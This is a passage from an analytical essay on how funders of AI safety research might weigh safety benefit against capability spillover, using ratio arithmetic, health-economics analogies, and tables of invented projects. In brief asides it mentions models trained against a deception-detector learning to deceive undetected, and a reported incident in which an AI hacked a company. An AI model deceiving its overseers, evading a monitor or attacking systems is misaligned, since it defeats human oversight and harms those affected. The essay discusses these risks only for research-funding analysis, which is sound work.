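The funder could instead average the spillover first, which gives 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 5, or about 0.26. Dividing the benefit by that gives a ratio of 3.9. If the break-even ratio is 10, the project passes easily by the first method but fails by the second.

The second method is right for a funder who wants the best result on average. If the funder funds 100 such projects, about 95 will each have a net benefit of 1 − 10 × 0.01, or 0.9, and the other five will each have a net benefit of 1 − 10 × 5, or −49. The gains total about 86 and the losses 245. In general, the average net benefit is positive exactly when the average benefit divided by the average spillover is above break-even. The average of the ratios can't show whether the average net benefit is positive, because it would still be 95 if the spillover in the bad case were 5,000 instead of 5.

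Health economists faced the same choice when they compared the costs and effects of treatments. *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) showed that dividing the average cost by the average effect follows from the theory behind cost-effectiveness analysis. Averaging the ratios is inconsistent and can lead to wasteful choices.

A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator might be close to zero. *Thinking outside the box* (Briggs, O'Brien and Blackhouse, 2002) illustrates this with a trial of implanted defibrillators, which cost C$49,115 more per patient than drug treatment. Patients with the device lived 0.23 years longer on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.12 years lost to 0.57 years gained. The best estimate was about C$214,000 per year of life gained, with a lower confidence limit of C$86,800 and no upper limit. Capability spillover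 is often as hard to distinguish from zero, and it can be negative if a project draws people away from capabilities work. Subtracting spillover from safety benefit avoids the problem, because a spillover near zero then has little effect on the result.

Readers of the forum post *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* worked out an exception using an example about malaria charities. One charity buys bednets for $1 each. Another will pay either 50 cents or $1.50 each, with equal probability. A $100 donation buys 100 nets through the first charity and either 200 or about 67 through the second, for an average of 133, although the average price is the same. Averaging the nets per dollar is correct here because the donor spends exactly $100 either way. Spillover would work like this only if safety groups had a fixed allowance of it and could stop when they had used it up. But a team can't publish only a fraction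 of a method to stay within an allowance, and it may take years to find out how much spillover there was.

More data could improve the estimate that the bad case has a 5% chance, but averaging the ratios would still be wrong. The example project breaks even if that chance is about 1.8%, and it takes many projects to tell 1.8% from 5%. If the true chance is 5%, a funder has a 36% chance of seeing no bad cases in 20 similar projects. The probability of seeing none doesn't fall below 5% until the funder has observed 59 projects.

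### Does a more valuable product count as spillover?

In a forum exchange, Hendrycks argued that plenty of safety research has no capability spillover, including work on honesty and most work on making models resistant to deliberate attacks. Christiano disagreed, pointing out that unreliable AI is a major obstacle to many applications and that a company like Google can hardly deploy a system that confidently states falsehoods. Research that solves either problem makes AI products more valuable.

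Hendrycks replied that he counts only general capabilities, such as reasoning, planning and efficiency, which help with a very wide range of tasks. In computer vision, the main general capability is accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, because it predicts performance on so many other tasks. Making a model resistant to attacks lowers its ImageNet accuracy, so he considers that safety work. He accepted that safer products could bring dangerous AI sooner, but thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also thought that objecting to every such effect would rule out too much, since even talking about the risks of AI can attract investment.

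Each position makes sense as a whole. Christiano defines spillover broadly and tolerates a good deal of it, because he thinks avoiding it would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety for small delays. Hendrycks defines it narrowly and wants researchers to keep it to a minimum. A funder who combined Christiano's broad definition with Hendrycks's strict limit would reject almost any safety work that customers might pay for, while combining the narrow definition with the tolerant limit would mean approving nearly everything.

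Measurement settles part of the dispute. Hendrycks divides truthfulness into accuracy, which he calls a capability, and two safety goals, honesty and calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. But Ren and colleagues, who include Hendrycks, found that calibration can look like a capability or a safety property, depending on the measure. The Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the correct answers, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. A measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. They concluded that intuitive arguments are a poor guide and that creators of new safety benchmarks should report the benchmarks' correlation with general capabilities.

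*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that AI agents have improved more slowly in reliability than in capability, so better performance alone may not make them dependable. This supports Hendrycks's view that reliability and capability are separate. It also supports Christiano's view, because if unreliability is holding products back, fixing it is worth a lot of money. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says in a footnote that "safety is itself an aspect of performance", since nobody wants an unsafe agent.

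A funder should choose a definition based on why spillover matters, since no experiment can settle the choice. Spillover matters because it brings dangerous AI nearer, so commercial value should count only to the extent that it does the same. Suppose a reliability method earns AI companies an extra $100 million and they spend half of it on research. If $50 billion buys a year of progress, as assumed in the earlier ceiling, the extra research brings capabilities forward by almost nine hours. That is 50 times the ceiling for the original $1 million grant. But if customers have only switched from one AI company to another, the industry has no extra money and the effect is close to zero.

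### When a project succeeds more than expected

*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* points out that models nobody understands are both harder to improve and riskier to rely on. A project that made models much easier to understand would therefore probably have more safety benefit and more spillover than its funder expected. Soares supports interpretability research, but in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* he encourages researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities.

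The table shows an invented project with a break-even ratio of 5.

| Outcome | Chance | Safety benefit | Capability spillover | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary success | 35% | 2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Breakthrough | 5% | 10 | 3 | −5 |

A funder who considers only an ordinary success would estimate a ratio of 20. The breakthrough has five times the safety benefit but 30 times the spillover, so it does harm. Over all three outcomes, the average benefit is 1.2 and the average spillover is 0.185, so the ratio is 6.5 and the project only narrowly passes.

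The link between benefit and spillover doesn't by itself change the average net benefit, which is always the average benefit minus X times the average spillover. It does change how uncertain the result is. In the notation used here, the formula that Briggs and colleagues give for the variance of the net benefit becomes

var(s) + X² × var(c) − 2X × cov(s, c)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when benefit and spillover tend to be high together. A positive covariance makes the net result less uncertain, because an unexpectedly large benefit partly offsets an unexpectedly large spillover.

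However, correlations between the inputs can change the average. In the estimate for the $2 million project, the funder multiplied how far a method spreads by the fraction of its effect that isn't redundant. Suppose the spread is equally likely to be 10 or 100, and the fraction is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Multiplying the averages, 55 and 0.5, gives 27.5. If the least redundant methods spread furthest, the true average is (2 + 80)/2, or 41. If the most redundant methods spread furthest, because everybody was already looking for them, it is (8 + 20)/2, or 14. The funder could therefore get both averages right and still produce an estimate that is about a third too low or almost twice too high.

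Records of how past projects affected both safety and capabilities would show which kind of link is more common. Until someone collects them, a funder can estimate the benefit and spillover together for each possible outcome, as in the table. It can also agree with the team on what to do after a breakthrough. If sharing the results only with trusted safety researchers would preserve half of the benefit and a tenth of the spillover, the breakthrough's net benefit would rise from −5 to 3.5, and the project's average net benefit would rise from about 0.3 to 0.7.

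### Can safety work backfire?

A project's safety benefit may be negative if people respond to safer AI by taking more risks. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model of this problem by Robert Trager and colleagues. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with every company. Each company can build an equally powerful system with less risk, or a more powerful system with the same risk. If competition pushes them all to build the more powerful system, AI could be just as dangerous a few years later as it would have been without the discovery.

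Modeling Cooperation also gives the best reply. People take more risks when they have seatbelts and bicycle helmets, but this usually cancels only part of the benefit. In the model, safety research can increase the total risk only under restrictive assumptions that are "highly unlikely to apply in practice". If companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, they can't exchange extra safety for extra power, so the research reduces risk. A small safety improvement may therefore help more when companies are reckless than when they are fairly careful. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research also helps companies build more powerful systems, which would cancel some of the benefit even for reckless companies.

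A safety project might also lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose the company won't release anything with more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its new system has a 20% chance. A safety project lowers that to 8%, and the company releases the system. If nobody would have released a similar system otherwise, the project has created an 8% risk. If a less careful company would have released one with the 20% risk, and now uses the safer method instead, the project has removed more than half the danger. With these numbers, the project reduces risk on average if the chance of such a release was above 40%. Competition between AI companies makes a high chance plausible, though less so if governments start to restrict releases.

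In another version of the argument, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* claims that accidents alarm people, who work harder on safety until accidents become rare and then relax. Preventing small accidents might therefore only replace work that the accidents would have prompted, or prevent a scare that would have led to an international treaty. The post cites the recent Hugging Face incident, in which an AI hacked a company, as giving companies much stronger reasons to invest in safety.

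Its author concedes that the harm is probably small, because minor accidents would prompt safety work that prevents larger ones anyway. The author also concedes that the argument stops applying once AI can take over the world, and that it doesn't count against ambitious alignment research that has little effect on today's accidents. Another weakness is that an accident is useful only if it is bad enough to alarm governments but mild enough to contain, and if governments then respond well. Those are a lot of conditions to rely on when the accident could be prevented instead.

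Finally, an AI that reliably does what its users want will also do what a would-be dictator wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. But they think some approaches need not, and that the size of the problem depends on the technique and the society that uses it. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could help censors but opposes halting the research. It argues that criminals and terrorists could use models much more easily without safeguards, and that alignment matters more as AI acts with less human oversight.

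These replies make it likely that most safety work has a positive benefit, but they don't rule out exceptions, and for those a ratio can be misleading. A project with a safety benefit of −1 and a spillover of −0.1 has a ratio of 10, the same as one with a benefit of 1 and a spillover of 0.1. Briggs and colleagues found a similar problem with treatments that both lengthen life and save money. A treatment that saves $2,000 and adds two years of life is better than one that saves $2,000 and adds one year, or one that saves $1,000 and adds two years, but its ratio of money saved to years added lies between theirs.

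The funder should therefore include the chance of backfiring in the average benefit and subtract the spillover afterwards. If a project has an 80% chance of producing 1 unit of benefit and a 20% chance of doing 2 units of harm, its average benefit is 0.4 units. With a break-even ratio of 10, it breaks even at 0.04 units of spillover. Better evidence about how companies decide what to release would improve the estimate of that 20% chance.

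### Who uses the result, and what else exists

A method's capability spillover depends on what other people do with it, so the amount isn't fixed. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* suggests asking how much effort will go into using a new technique for capabilities research, and how the results would differ if its inventor had never published it.

The safety benefit also depends on how companies use the research, and some uses could make their products more dangerous. Suppose a team publishes a tool that detects when a model is deceiving its developers. One company might use it to decide which models not to release. Another might train its models until the tool stops flagging them, which could teach them to deceive in ways the tool misses.

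Some critics also worry that if a safeguard slows development and no law requires it, only careful companies will use it, and they may fall behind reckless ones. A safeguard that makes products more reliable doesn't have this problem, since every company has a reason to adopt it. So the commercial value that Christiano and Hendrycks argued about can both cause spillover and lead companies to adopt a safety method.

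But if companies want a safeguard that much, they might have paid for it themselves. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that companies invest in safety until another dollar spent on it would earn no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. An outside project that does the same work may only save them money, which they can spend on moving faster. The author doesn't think this effect is very important, because companies' safety budgets are so small.

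Later inventions can also change the ratio greatly. Suppose that two techniques each add 1 unit of capability by themselves but 10 units together. If a safety team publishes one of them and the other never appears, the spillover is 1. If the other exists or will soon, the spillover is 9, because companies would have gained 1 unit from the other technique anyway. If the safety benefit is 10 in both cases, the ratio is 10 in the first and about 1.1 in the second. This happened with RLHF, which became much more valuable once there was a language model as capable as GPT-3 to use it on.

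Talking to likely users can improve an estimate, but nobody can use data to predict what somebody will invent in three years. If the funder thinks there is a 20% chance that the second technique will appear, the average spillover is 2.6 and the ratio is 3.8. The funder should make a new estimate just before publication, when it knows more about what else exists and the team can still keep the method private.

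### Wishful estimates and excessive caution

The people who know most about a project are usually the ones seeking money for it, so they have reasons to exaggerate its safety benefit and play down its spillover. The funder's own staff may also want to support work they have spent months discussing. But a funder can approve too many bad projects even if everyone is honest.

Suppose that 90 projects all have a true ratio of 6 and the break-even ratio is 10, so none of them deserves funding. Each estimate is equally likely to be half the true ratio, correct, or double. About 30 projects will have an estimated ratio of 12, and the funder will approve all of them because their ratios were overestimated. If the funder also required a second, independent estimate with the same kinds of error to exceed 10, only about ten of those 30 would pass, which would prevent two-thirds of the mistakes. The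 second estimate would prevent fewer if both reviewers relied on the applicant for the same facts.

These problems are one reason Hendrycks prefers a simple rule against spillover. Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommended that researchers measure a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities, which at least gives outsiders something to check.

Too much caution can do just as much harm, since avoiding 30% of topics would reduce the safety field's output by more than 30%. Christiano guessed that avoiding topics does at least two to four times as much harm as a proportional cut.

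Whether it is worthwhile to avoid only the worst topics depends on how much harm spillover does. Suppose the field's work is worth 100 units, and one-twentieth of its topics cause four-fifths of the spillover. By Christiano's guess, dropping those topics would lose 10 to 20 units of that value. If all the spillover does 10 units of harm, dropping them prevents only 8 and isn't worthwhile, but if it does 40, dropping them prevents 32 and is clearly worthwhile.

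Christiano was more sympathetic to delaying some work, such as research that needs larger models than exist today, than to avoiding a topic permanently. With a delay, the field loses some time but still gets the discoveries.

Caution also introduces bias, because people rarely notice the benefits of research that never happened. A reviewer may face years of criticism for approving the next RLHF but will probably never hear again about a valuable safety method they rejected. A funder could partly correct for both biases by recording its estimates and later checking a random sample of the projects it rejected as well as those it approved. Some rejected teams will have found money elsewhere, so their results can show whether the funder was too cautious.

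### What a funder can still decide

Even a very uncertain estimate can be enough for some decisions. A funder can work out the break-even value of whichever input it knows least about. If a project will bring safety work forward by about four days and the acceleration weight is 10, it breaks even at 9.6 hours of spillover. The funder only has to judge whether the spillover is likely to average more than that. If the plausible range is ten minutes to two hours, the project passes and further study is unnecessary. If the range is one hour to three days, the funder should find out more or ask the team to change its plans.

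It can do the same when it doesn't know the break-even ratio. Briggs and colleagues recommend plotting the probability that a treatment is worthwhile against every amount society might pay for an extra year of life. The table applies this to the project at the start of this section, which has a 5% chance of a large spillover. It also shows the average and worst results.

| Break-even ratio | Chance that the project does net good | Average net benefit | Worst case |
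|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.74 | −4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.22 | −14 |
| 10 | 95% | −1.6 | −49 |

The chance of doing good is the same in the last three rows, but the average falls from a clear gain to a clear loss, so a funder who looked only at that chance would miss the main danger. Judged by the average, the project is a good choice for anyone whose break-even ratio is below about 3.9, so people who disagree about whether that ratio should be 0.1 or 3 can still agree to fund it.

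Outside review is most useful for the inputs that could change the decision. Reviewers should have nothing to gain from the grant, and at least one should know how AI companies would use the method. The funder could also ask each applicant for a short assessment of the project's possible benefits and harms, and share it with the reviewers only after they have made their own estimates, so that it doesn't influence them.

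*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that pays only for projects whose measured spillover is below a threshold. To leave room for error, the threshold is set lower than the level at which spillover would do net harm. In the paper's model, that harmful level is higher if the deployment of advanced AI is far off, and lower if a lot of safety work remains. The fund would use the method of Ren and colleagues, which measures spillover by how closely the work is correlated with general capabilities. The proposal's weak point is that this method can miss a cheap technique that later spreads to every company.

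A limit on what the team publishes can deal with such a technique directly. Suppose the team in the table agrees to keep its method private, and so lose the whole safety benefit, if the spillover looks likely to be large. With a break-even ratio of 10, the average net benefit rises from −1.6 to almost 0.9, and the team loses only 5% of its expected safety benefit. The agreement works only if somebody recognises the danger before publication, and the team has to catch about two out of three dangerous cases for the project to break even.
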